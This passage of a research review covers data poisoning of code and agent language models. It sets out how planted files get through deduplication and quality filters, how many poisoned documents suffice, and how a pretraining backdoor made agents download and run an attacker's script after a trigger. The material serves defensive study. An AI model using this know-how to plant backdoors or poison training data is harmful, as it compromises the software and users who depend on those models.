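Swaelens also argued that the vulnerable code vendors scrape from the internet has already poisoned their models, and that the greatest current risk is that people accept the models' output unchecked. An attacker might therefore spend months planting a flaw that the model would have written anyway.

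Insecure code was spreading before anyone used these models. Dark Reading cites a study of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 69 of 2,560 C++ snippets contained vulnerabilities. Those 69 snippets led to vulnerable code in more than 2,800 public projects.

Recent tests also found that models often write insecure code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 new models on 80 coding tasks each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, writing secure code in 68 per cent of them, and six of the 11 models scored between 50 and 53 per cent. The average over four years and more than 100 models was 56 per cent. Veracode's 2025 edition reported insecure code in 45 per cent of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), which means 55 per cent was secure, so the overall rate has barely changed. Veracode sells security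 products and has an interest in these findings, but other researchers have reported similar or higher rates of insecure code.

*Broken by Default* (2026) gave each of seven models 500 prompts and found vulnerabilities in 55.8 per cent of the results on average. The rate ranged from 48.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) tested seven tools on 81 Python prompts, used CodeQL and GPT-4o to judge the answers, and found that at least 73 per cent of the snippets were vulnerable. That study used older models, including Claude 3 and GPT-4o.

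All these figures come from risky tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how often everyday code is flawed. Veracode's tasks offer the model a choice between a secure and an insecure method, and the 81 Python prompts cover well-known kinds of weakness. People also make these mistakes. *GenSIaC* (2025) describes an experiment in which 58 students wrote a small program in C, some with an AI assistant. The assisted group's rate of security bugs was no more than 10 per cent higher than the other group's. This doesn't weaken the sceptics' argument, which depends only on attackers already being able to find plenty of flaws, whoever wrote them.

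What poisoning adds is the difference between two rates. If a clean model writes a given flaw in a share r₀ of relevant cases and the poisoned model writes it in a share r₁, the attacker gains

r₁ − r₀

The Covert attack raised a small model's rate of path traversal flaws from 12.5 to 78 per cent, a gain of 65.5 percentage points. Poisoning can add much less where models already fail often. In Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), models failed to protect against one form of cross-site scripting in 85 per cent of tests, so poisoning could add at most 15 points on tasks like those.

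The usual reply is that a planted flaw is more useful to an attacker than a random one because he knows what to look for. He chose the flaw and the situation that triggers it, so he can prepare an exploit before there are any victims. An outsider who knows only that about half of a model's answers on risky tasks are insecure can't tell which answers those are.

Kordonsky and colleagues weaken that reply by showing that unpoisoned models repeat their mistakes. They had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, build web applications, then scanned the results to record which flaws tended to accompany each visible feature, such as a login form or a file upload. They then tried to predict the hidden flaws in new applications by the same model from the visible features alone. In 69.4 per cent of the new applications, at least one prediction matched a flaw that CodeQL had found, compared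 with 10.1 per cent for the same number of random guesses. The predictions averaged about five kinds of flaw per application, and the experiment cost about $420.

An attacker using Kordonsky's method must know or work out which model wrote the application, and a match means only that a scanner flagged that type of flaw, which he may not be able to exploit. A poisoner doesn't have these limits and knows the exact code he planted, but he has to find programs that contain it. Kordonsky's method lets an attacker start with the company he wants to attack and look for its likely weaknesses. For ordinary flaws, the poisoner's extra knowledge seems a small advantage for months of waiting.

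This objection conflicts somewhat with the one about checking output. Kordonsky and colleagues counted flaws that scanners can detect, and a careful company would find and fix many of those. Against such a company, a disguised flaw like CodeBreaker's could be worth planting, because it might remain after the ordinary ones were fixed. If a company never scans, the attacker doesn't need the disguise but also has many unplanted flaws to choose from.

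The base rate matters least when the payload is something a clean model would almost never produce, such as the attacker's own web address. A package recommendation falls in between, because models sometimes invent package names. Ryu and colleagues describe earlier work on attackers who register those names and wait for developers to install the packages. That attack needs no poisoning, but it works only with names that models happen to invent, while a poisoner could choose the name.

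## Whether planted code survives collection, deduplication and filtering

A planted file can affect a model only if it is still in the corpus when training starts. Little is known about how closed vendors clean their data, but developers of open models have described their pipelines in far more detail. Those descriptions are the best available guide to the filtering a planted file would go through, though a commercial vendor may run stricter, undisclosed checks.

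### Which repositories get in

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account, describing a code collection and the three StarCoder2 models that the BigCode project trained on it. BigCode is an open research effort led by the companies ServiceNow and Hugging Face. BigCode started from the 6 September 2023 version of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that regularly copies public repositories. It took the latest archived copy of every GitHub repository and kept only the main branch, which is the repository's current official version.

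BigCode set no minimum popularity, so a project with no stars was eligible as long as the archive had copied it in time. The archive exists to preserve code, so a repository that GitHub took down soon after the archive copied it could presumably still have entered the collection.

BigCode next filtered the code by licence. About 97 per cent of the repositories had no licence information at the repository level, so BigCode ran a tool that detects licences in individual files. It kept code with a permissive licence or none, and dropped commercial code and copyleft code, whose licence requires reusers to share their work on the same terms. This does not protect against poisoning, because whoever publishes a repository also chooses its licence.

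Other developers do filter repositories by popularity. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers accepted only GitHub repositories with at least ten stars. For *Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance set stricter requirements for commits, the recorded changes to a project. It collected them from 140,000 repositories that each had at least 100 stars, ten forks (copies made by other users), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. An attacker can buy ten stars more easily than fake 100 days of maintenance.

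Outsiders can also put text into other people's projects by opening issues or pull requests. BigCode trained on both. It kept only pull requests that someone had approved or merged, so a person who knew the project would usually have had to accept an attacker's change before it entered the corpus. It filtered issues more crudely, deleting very short ones, removing comments by bots, and discarding many conversations that had only one participant.

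### Removing duplicates

Programmers often fork whole projects and paste files from one into another, and nearly 75 per cent of the files in the raw collection that *OpenCoder* (2024) describes were exact duplicates. Model developers remove these by computing a fingerprint of each file's contents and keeping one file per fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a new fingerprint, so most pipelines also run near-deduplication, which removes files that are almost identical to another.

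Near-deduplication compares the short runs of consecutive words and symbols that files contain. BigCode used runs of five. Suppose two files contain 100 distinct runs each and share 90 of them. Together they contain 110 distinct runs, and their similarity, known as the Jaccard similarity, is

J = 90 / 110 ≈ 0.82

BigCode set its deduplication threshold at 0.7, so it would have kept only one of these two files. *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) used a threshold of 0.85, which would have kept both.

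The Stack v2 still had 784 million files after deduplication, which would make about 300 quadrillion pairs, too many to compare directly. Pipelines therefore use MinHash, which assigns a pseudo-random number to every run in a file and records the smallest. The chance that two files have the same smallest number equals their similarity, so repeating this with many different numberings estimates that similarity. A second technique groups files whose numbers tend to match, so the program compares only likely duplicates. The aiXcoder-7B developers used 256 numberings, which would typically put the estimate for the pair above within two or three hundredths of the true value.

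When BigCode found a group of similar files, it kept the one from the repository with more stars and forks, and used the latest commit date to break ties. An attacker who uploads one poisoned file to 500 repositories therefore ends up with a single copy in the corpus. If the attacker instead copies a file from a well-known project and alters a line or two, deduplication will probably keep the original and discard the altered copy. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which describes a code model for industrial uses, reports that the model's developers also merge forks at the level of whole repositories and look for duplicates across data sources.

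Near-deduplication does not remove files that carry the same payload inside otherwise different programs, because the files share too few runs of text. Developers use it to keep a model from training repeatedly on the same text, and did not design it to find harmful code.

An experiment's count of planted files may overstate how many would reach training. Aghakhani et al. and Yan et al. each planted 160 files. Removing near-duplicates could cut these to 20 if they were eight versions each of 20 originals, but would remove none if every file were a different program. The success rates come from fine-tuning sets that contained all 160, so they apply to a real pipeline only if about that many distinct files survive, or if the attacker publishes more to replace those removed.

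### What the removal figures mean

Developers report discarding enormous amounts of data, which might suggest that a planted file has little chance.

| Step | Pipeline | Reported removal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact deduplication | *OpenCoder* | Nearly 75% of files were exact duplicates |
| Near-deduplication | *The Stack* (2022), BigCode's first collection | 38.6% of files, 53.7% of volume |
| Near-deduplication of notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science site | Lozhkov and colleagues | 78% of notebooks |
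| Deduplication and a syntax check | *Seed-Coder* | About 98% of raw volume |
| Steps after cleaning | *UltraData-Code* (2026) | 44% of 7.11 billion records |
| Malware scan | Lozhkov and colleagues | 0.009% of files |
| Quality score from a model | *Seed-Coder* | Lowest-scoring 10% or so of files |

But most of the large figures count removed copies. Deleting three of four identical files still leaves one copy of the program, so deduplication is unlikely to remove an attacker's file if it is distinct. Whether that file survives depends mainly on how many files the other steps remove.

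The Stack v2 provides a rough estimate of how much Python code survives filtering after deduplication. Of the 56.93 million Python files left after deduplication, 56.19 million went into the training data for the largest StarCoder2 model, a loss of about 1.3 per cent. These later steps removed machine-generated files, files with extremely long lines or large blocks of encoded data, malware, and code whose owners had asked BigCode to remove it. They reduced Python's volume by 18 per cent, so they mostly removed unusually large files. Other languages lost far more because BigCode cut JavaScript and Java to keep them from dominating, and kept only a small part of the HTML.

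### Malware scans and quality scores

BigCode scanned its files with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and added extra signatures, which are patterns that identify known malware. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files. It wouldn't catch a file that encrypts data in ECB mode, because the file contains no malware. It also wouldn't catch a call to an attacker's web service unless someone had already reported the address.

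Finding an insecure setting takes a different tool, a vulnerability scanner, and the steps that Lozhkov and colleagues describe don't include one. Researchers designed the later attacks to evade such scanners. Yan and colleagues, for example, used three scanners while disguising their code and two more to check the result. The disguise would have been unnecessary at this stage against a pipeline like BigCode's, which wouldn't have scanned even the plainly visible payloads of the first attack for vulnerabilities. A vendor could easily add a scanner, and some developers may already do something similar. *Every Sample Matters* (2025), which describes the Ling-Coder-Lite model, lists "security sanitization" alongside filtering and deduplication in the cleaning stage.

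The main change since The Stack v2 is that developers now use language models to judge code quality. For Seed-Coder, ByteDance used a large model to score 222,066 files from 0 to 10, then trained a smaller model to imitate the scores using less compute. ByteDance ran the smaller model on all its GitHub files and removed roughly the lowest-scoring tenth. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar small scorer trained to approximate a larger one.

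Seed-Coder scored code on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. Reusability requires code to be free of syntax and logical errors, so a scorer might catch an incorrect program, but none of the four criteria covers security. A tidy, well-commented file that uses a weak encryption mode would probably score well, and it wouldn't need an especially high score to stay because only 10 per cent was cut.

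Selecting code for a particular purpose could be a bigger obstacle. One subset of UltraData-Code contains files selected for quality, algorithmic content and their role in a project. Many published attacks involve files that serve web pages or load templates, which seem unlikely to qualify as algorithmic. A vendor that trained mainly on such a subset might exclude much of this poison without looking for it.

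Some developers also rewrite code before training on it. JoyAI-LLM Flash's developers had a language model turn functions and files into something more like instructions and documentation, and kept results that scored above 7. InCoder-32B's developers standardised formatting and removed commented-out code. Removing commented-out code could delete some payloads hidden in comments, and standardising formatting would erase the formatting differences that Tran and colleagues used as a trigger. An insecure choice could still survive rewriting that preserves what a program does.

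### Wrong code in a reproduced pipeline

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on deliberately bad code from Poison Fountain, a working anti-AI poisoning service. The team collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and about half were code. Three team members checked a sample of 164 code files by hand and found that 66.5 per cent contained invented functions, misused real ones, false claims or broken logic.

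They then ran the code through their reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline. It kept 93.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain files, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary files taken directly from GitHub. Filtering barely changed the share of defective files, which was 65.2 per cent afterwards. The pipeline checked the form of the files, and nearly all of them were syntactically valid.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 180 poisoned files from the TrojanPuzzle experiments, each paired with its clean original. The poisoned files survived filtering at most 3.3 percentage points less often than the clean ones. This is the closest thing to a direct test of a published code attack against a documented pipeline.

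Six language models received the same instructions as the human checkers, and none matched them well. The best reached 0.57 against the human labels on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The humans scored 0.92 among themselves on a related measure. The models were worst at faults that require reading the whole document, such as broken logic. The test did not include the strongest models of 2026, which might do better but would be expensive to run on a corpus of hundreds of millions of files. On the text half of the material, two quality classifiers from public pipelines tended to give the poison higher scores than real web pages. One put 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English web pages. Zhang and colleagues didn't run a Seed-Coder-style scorer on the code.

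The 93.6 per cent figure has several weaknesses as an estimate of what an attacker could expect. It applies only if the files have already reached public repositories, and the filters Zhang and colleagues list include neither a popularity rule nor a malware scan. The sample was also small, which probably made deduplication look weaker than it is. Poison Fountain reuses real identifiers and boilerplate from its sources. If its files are lightly altered versions of real ones, a full corpus would also contain the originals. Near-deduplication could then match the pairs, and BigCode's preference for files from popular repositories would tend to keep the originals. Few such matches could occur among only a thousand or so files.

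Zhang and colleagues found material from anti-AI tools in collections that model developers use. Common Crawl stored 704 captures from three such sites between January and June 2026. Deduplication reduces the 179 captures from one site to 55 distinct documents, because the site reused a small pool of pages under many addresses. It helps less against Poison Fountain, which generates a new page for every request and whose 14 captures were all different.

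Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated text. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the two crawls they searched, and one of them was among more than 443 million FineWeb documents. This shows that such material can get into a finished training set, though the filters for web text removed nearly all of it. None of the 36 pages came from a code repository.

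### Attacks on collection itself

An attacker can also exploit the way a dataset is assembled. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined ten datasets and described two ways of doing this. One relies on the fact that many large datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. If a listed domain has expired, anyone can buy it and serve different content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Zhang and colleagues cite the paper's finding that it would have cost about $60 to poison 0.01 per cent of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

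The second method targets sites that are copied for datasets at a particular moment, such as Wikipedia. The attacker makes a malicious edit just before the copy, so editors have no time to undo it. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this size.

They also contributed changes to the most popular tool for downloading such datasets, so that it can check whether a file still matches a fingerprint of the original. This check stops the expired-domain attack only if the dataset includes fingerprints and the person downloading it uses them. To counter last-minute edits, they proposed copying pages in a random order, or waiting before including new content so that trusted moderators can reverse bad changes.

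The expired-domain attack works poorly on code. BigCode published Software Heritage identifiers for the files in The Stack v2. Each identifier is computed from the file's contents, so an attacker can't change a file without changing its identifier. But the identifiers don't protect against files that were already malicious when the archive copied them.

The last-minute attack is also less relevant, because an attacker who owns a repository doesn't have to time the change to land just before a snapshot. Wikipedia's editors look for bad edits and reverse them, but nobody does this for an obscure repository, where a file can stay for years until a snapshot includes it, unless GitHub removes it first. A delay before collection would therefore help mainly if somebody reported the repository in the meantime.

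### Comments planted on web pages

The most complete estimate of how much planted material survives from publication to corpus comes from a study of web comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who uses automated tools to post comments on other people's sites. To avoid harming real sites, they worked on pages that Common Crawl had already stored, replacing existing comments with question-and-answer passages averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools that prepare data for the open Olmo 3 models.

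They broke the chance of inclusion into three parts. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section that an attacker might use. The step that extracts plain text from a web page kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. Filtering for basic quality rules, English and overall quality then left 5.5 per cent of those:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

That is 0.13 per cent, or about one page in 750. It is more than Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in the Olmo training data. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted pages into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

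Deduplication had no effect on survival. The filters passed 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments. Most of the losses therefore happened because the filters discard most web pages, regardless of their comments.

Graf and colleagues used the same analysis to rule out paid advertisements as a way to insert text, because the plain text that these pipelines extract doesn't include the ads' content. In their tests, rewriting by a language model removed the signal from less natural kinds of poison, such as text meant to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of planted claims about the world survived.

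The estimate depends on one public pipeline. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the first factor may be too high, because a site can have bot defences that don't appear in its stored pages.

### What nobody has measured for repositories

Repositories differ from comment sections in ways that mostly favour the attacker. He controls the repository, so he doesn't need another site to accept his text, and the published code pipelines keep most distinct files while the web pipelines discard most pages. At a survival rate of 93.6 per cent, he would need to plant 267 files to leave 250 in the corpus, compared with 190,000 attempts for comments. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because the figure for files leaves out collection and the figure for comments includes it. Even so, it suggests that low survival rates for web pages shouldn't reassure a vendor about its code data.

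How far the advantage holds probably depends most on how a vendor picks repositories. Under BigCode's rules, a new and unknown project counted as much as any other unless its files resembled someone else's. Under a ten-star minimum, it contributes nothing until its owner earns or buys the stars. Rules like those for Seed-Coder's commit data would also require it to have a history.

None of these studies published harmless files in ordinary public repositories and then looked for them in a finished dataset, which would be the direct experiment. Zhang and colleagues left out a tool that packages poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub, because testing it would have meant creating accounts and publishing the material. They also point out that searching for known fragments of Poison Fountain's output fails, because each planted error they confirmed appeared only once in their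 2,000 samples.

Researchers could test whether planted code survives with an open dataset such as The Stack v2, because they can look up which files it contains. They could place marked files of several kinds, some repeated and some varied, in repositories with and without stars, then measure separate survival rates for selection, deduplication and filtering on a full-size corpus. Outsiders can't do this with a vendor's closed corpus.

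## Whether a few files still count at commercial scale and after post-training

Suppose 250 planted files get through a vendor's filters. They make up a tiny share of the corpus, and the vendor will train the model much further before selling it. The files can still do harm if their effect depends on their number rather than their share of the corpus, and if that effect survives post-training.

### The 250-document result

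Most earlier experiments set the amount of poison as a percentage of the corpus, often 0.1 per cent. Anthropic objected that a fixed percentage requires more poison as models grow, so experiments eventually assume volumes that would probably never exist. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) fixed the number of files instead.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and twice that amount. In each of these eight set-ups, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

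The attack aimed to make models output gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, a score for how unpredictable text is, and counted a rise of 50 as a visible breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

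The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest one. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though that model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean data.

A second payload gave the same pattern. The researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family (unrelated to the code completion tool of that name) and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before it adjusts its weights.

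Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. Using an invented phrase as the trigger probably helps too, because clean text almost never contains it and so does little to counteract the poison. An attack that relies on a common coding situation lacks that advantage. When Aghakhani and colleagues tripled their fine-tuning set, a common situation still worked as a trigger for path traversal, but nobody has tested this over a range close to the one Souly and colleagues covered.

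Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, including on a commercial model. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. But they supplied that data themselves, as paying customers can, and publishing a repository doesn't give an attacker that access.

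They then looked for formulas to fit their results. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is almost no growth. In pretraining, the number didn't depend on the dataset's size. They warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, and that small changes to the data can change the equation. A 10-trillion-token corpus would be nearly 40 times larger than their largest, which held 260 billion tokens. The pattern may well continue that far, but the formulas can't establish that it does.

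### Where the share still matters

The count applies to attacks that teach one specific response. For a degradation attack, the share of the corpus is the more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether someone had corrupted part of their data, and compared them on clean text. The damage roughly followed

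Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as poison gets scarcer. Halder and colleagues prove that if training responds smoothly to the poison, a should be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their models, though, the exponents weren't whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time.

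To explain this, they built a simplified model in which much of what there is to learn comes from rare examples. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects the model from poison but also throws away useful rare data, and this trade-off produces a fractional exponent. The exponent depends on the amount of data per parameter. In one illustrative case, with their measure of rarity set to 3, it is 0.6 when data and parameters grow in proportion and 1.33 when data are plentiful. A tenth of the poison would then do about a quarter of the damage in the first case and about a twentieth in the second.

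This theory describes a much simpler system than a language model, and Halder and colleagues hypothesize that it is linked to real training. In practice, though, it implies that 250 files would be negligible for someone who wants to make a model worse in general. Even a poison rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 10 billion poisoned tokens in a 10-trillion-token corpus.

### What further training removes

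Souly and colleagues kept training some of their German-switching models on only clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate, which had been close to 100 per cent, slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, in ways they couldn't explain.

Souly and colleagues also imitated post-training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This brought the attack's success rate to almost zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 such examples cut it below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But this training targeted the payload directly, and a vendor doesn't know what an attacker has planted. The nearest equivalent for code would be training that rewards secure answers in general, which might suppress an insecure habit even if nobody knew about it. Souly and colleagues state that they did not test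 realistic post-training or demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) did include post-training in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested filters on Poison Fountain's code.) They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation).

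Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. Models that had learned to produce gibberish after a trigger still did so for up to 100 per cent of prompts. Models taught to repeat their private instructions on cue leaked more of them than a standard extraction attack got from clean models, except at the smallest size. The third attack, which had no trigger, taught models to favour one product over another or to make false comparisons, such as saying that California is larger than Texas, and the trained chatbots kept a consistent bias.

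The fourth attack was meant to make models obey harmful requests after a trigger. It failed before post-training began, because the models never learned to give coherent harmful answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suspect that this behaviour needs more examples than the others, or a more capable model. They trained on about 5 per cent of the data that a full run of the same recipe would use.

They also lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent, about 1 million tokens of their corpus, but not at 0.0001 per cent, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' threshold lies within that range, between 168,000 tokens (100 documents) and 420,000 (250 documents). Two groups with different corpora and different poison therefore found that roughly the same amount of poison was needed, and in one of the experiments the effect outlasted post-training.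 This is good evidence that a small, fixed amount of poison is enough for a gibberish attack.

The evidence on planted preferences is weaker. Graf and colleagues, whose study of web comments also included training experiments, poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the sentence favouring the attacker's choice. Poisoning at a 0.1 per cent rate raised this by 19 percentage points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. Larger models retained less of the effect. The smallest kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, about 40 per cent, while the two largest kept under 15 per cent.

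Neither group tested a recommendation for an obscure package, which would have less clean text to counter it than a preference between two famous companies. Graf and colleagues found that poison written as a labelled chat or a question and answer left small traces in the largest model, while the same claims without labels left none.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

All these payloads are text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether pretraining poison could make a finished agent do something harmful on a user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, using Alibaba's Qwen3 design. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it.

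This design partly answers the objection that an attacker can't change the attack after training. The command stays fixed, but the attacker can rewrite the script at the address at any time.

After pretraining, the researchers turned each model into a command-line agent in three stages, all with clean data. They first fine-tuned it on about 135,000 examples, half of them terminal tasks, plus some safety data. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable results. For the 4-billion-parameter model, pretraining took four and a half days and the three later stages took about 17 hours.

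The experiments used two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which appears without any action by the attacker when someone at that company uses the agent. Some poisoned documents imitated a conversation in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in prose, and these worked far better. With the company-name trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter agent was 92.7 per cent with prose and 3.2 per cent with imitation conversations.

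Post-training did not remove the backdoor. When the trigger was present, the poisoned agents gave the malicious command in 92.0 per cent of tries after the first stage, 91.3 per cent after the second and 92.7 per cent after the third. The rate was lower before post-training because the model hadn't yet learned the agent's format. Without the trigger, the agents gave the command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries. They also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a vendor that checked only general ability would have seen no difference.

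### What 92.7 per cent means

Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 answers contained the command. Their reason is that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care who is affected. For a specific request from a specific person, the relevant figure is the single-try rate, which was 50.9 per cent for the company name and 1.8 per cent for the rare string.

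The two measures can be far apart even when the model is fairly willing. In one run with the rare string, about 4 per cent of single tries succeeded. If every prompt had carried that same chance, the share of prompts with at least one hit in 32 tries would have been

1 − (1 − 0.04)³² ≈ 73 per cent

The measured share was 20 per cent, so the hits were concentrated on a minority of prompts. Repetition would have gained the attacker little on most of the others.

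The gap between the two triggers also needs careful interpretation, because Hu and colleagues tested them on different kinds of request. The prompts with the company name asked for help setting something up, sometimes with a remote script, so downloading and running a script was already close to what the user wanted. For the rare string, they deliberately removed requests to download or install anything. The controls they describe don't include the same set-up requests with another company's path. Clean models never produced the attacker's address, so the poison caused the behaviour, but the company name may not explain all of the 92.7 per cent.

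### The strong result and the small budget

The abstract puts the 92 per cent success rate in the same sentence as a poison rate of 0.0005 per cent. The two figures come from different runs with different triggers. At 0.0005 per cent, the corpus contained 2,500 poisoned documents. The main experiments used 0.1 per cent, which is 200 times as much:

2,500 × 200 = 500,000 documents

Hu and colleagues generated prose documents on 500 topics in each of 20 subject areas, covering each topic in 50 styles, which confirms the total of 500,000.

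| Trigger, in the 4-billion-parameter agent | Poisoned documents | Prompts with a hit in 32 tries | Single tries that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name, average of three runs | About 500,000 | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, average of three runs | About 500,000 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare string, one run | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| Rare string, one run | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| Company name, one run | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

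With 2,500 documents, the agent gave the malicious command on about 14 of 1,000 prompts, and in one of every 1,400 tries overall. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is real but tiny. The attack was slightly less effective with 20 times as many documents, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

The experiments did not include the company-name trigger at 2,500 or 50,000 documents in the largest model. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents with that trigger produced no hits after the last stage. All five runs with 250 documents failed, across three model sizes and both triggers.

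This result is hard to compare with the 250-document result by file count, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' averaged 1,680. At the shorter length, 250 documents hold only 50,000 tokens. The fairer comparison is with Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document run, which had about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment. A similar amount of poison therefore broke a model's output almost completely in one experiment and planted a command that almost never fired in the other. The experiments differ in other ways, including the post-training that only Hu and colleagues applied. But the comparison suggests that the number of files needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to learn, a possibility that Souly and colleagues had left open.

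Hu and colleagues' smaller runs can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters for this payload. With 50,000 rare-string documents in a 40-billion-token corpus, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent produced hits on 20.8 per cent of prompts. With the same number in 100 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced hits on 0.8 per cent. Dilution might explain the drop, but so might variation between runs. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent averaged only 4.0 per cent across three runs with about 500,000 such documents, and those runs ranged from 0.3 to 9.4 per cent, so a single run per setting is weak evidence.

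### From small models to commercial ones

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because the attack succeeded more often on larger models. With the company-name trigger, the success rate was 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 at 1.7 billion and 92.7 at 4 billion. But in their main runs they trained all three models on the same corpus, while a vendor usually trains a larger model on more text. The smallest model was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on 25, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

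Other experiments disagree about the trend. Souly and colleagues found that the attack worked equally well at every model size. Zhang, Rando and colleagues saw no clear pattern except for the attack that extracts private instructions, which worked better on larger models. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models. These groups used different payloads and post-training, and none tested a model above 13 billion parameters, so the direction of the trend for commercial models is an open question.

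Commercial post-training is also longer and more varied than anything in these experiments. The last training stage for the agents in Hu and colleagues' study used 200 tasks and sometimes lowered the success rate slightly. Hu and colleagues point out that many vendors now add a middle stage on selected, higher-quality data after pretraining, and that nobody knows how this affects poisoning. A code-heavy middle stage like Microsoft's could strengthen the planted behavior if it included the poisoned files, but otherwise its clean code might weaken that behavior.

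All of these experiments also begin with the poison already in the corpus. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples. They did not measure how practical this is, but cite Carlini and colleagues' work on expired domains and Wikipedia edits as evidence. Zhang, Rando and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison 0.27 per cent of their corpus through Wikipedia alone. That estimate depends on Wikipedia making up 4.3 per cent of the data, and neither figure applies to code repositories. Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to a web collection that had already been filtered.

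The attack is much more realistic if it needs only a few hundred files. Getting 250 files past a vendor's selection rules is a modest task if the rules resemble those of the open code collections. Getting 500,000 distinct documents in would take far more work and give the vendor or GitHub many more chances to notice a repeated address. If success depends on the share of poisoned data instead of the number of files, reaching 0.1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take 50 million documents of 200 tokens each.

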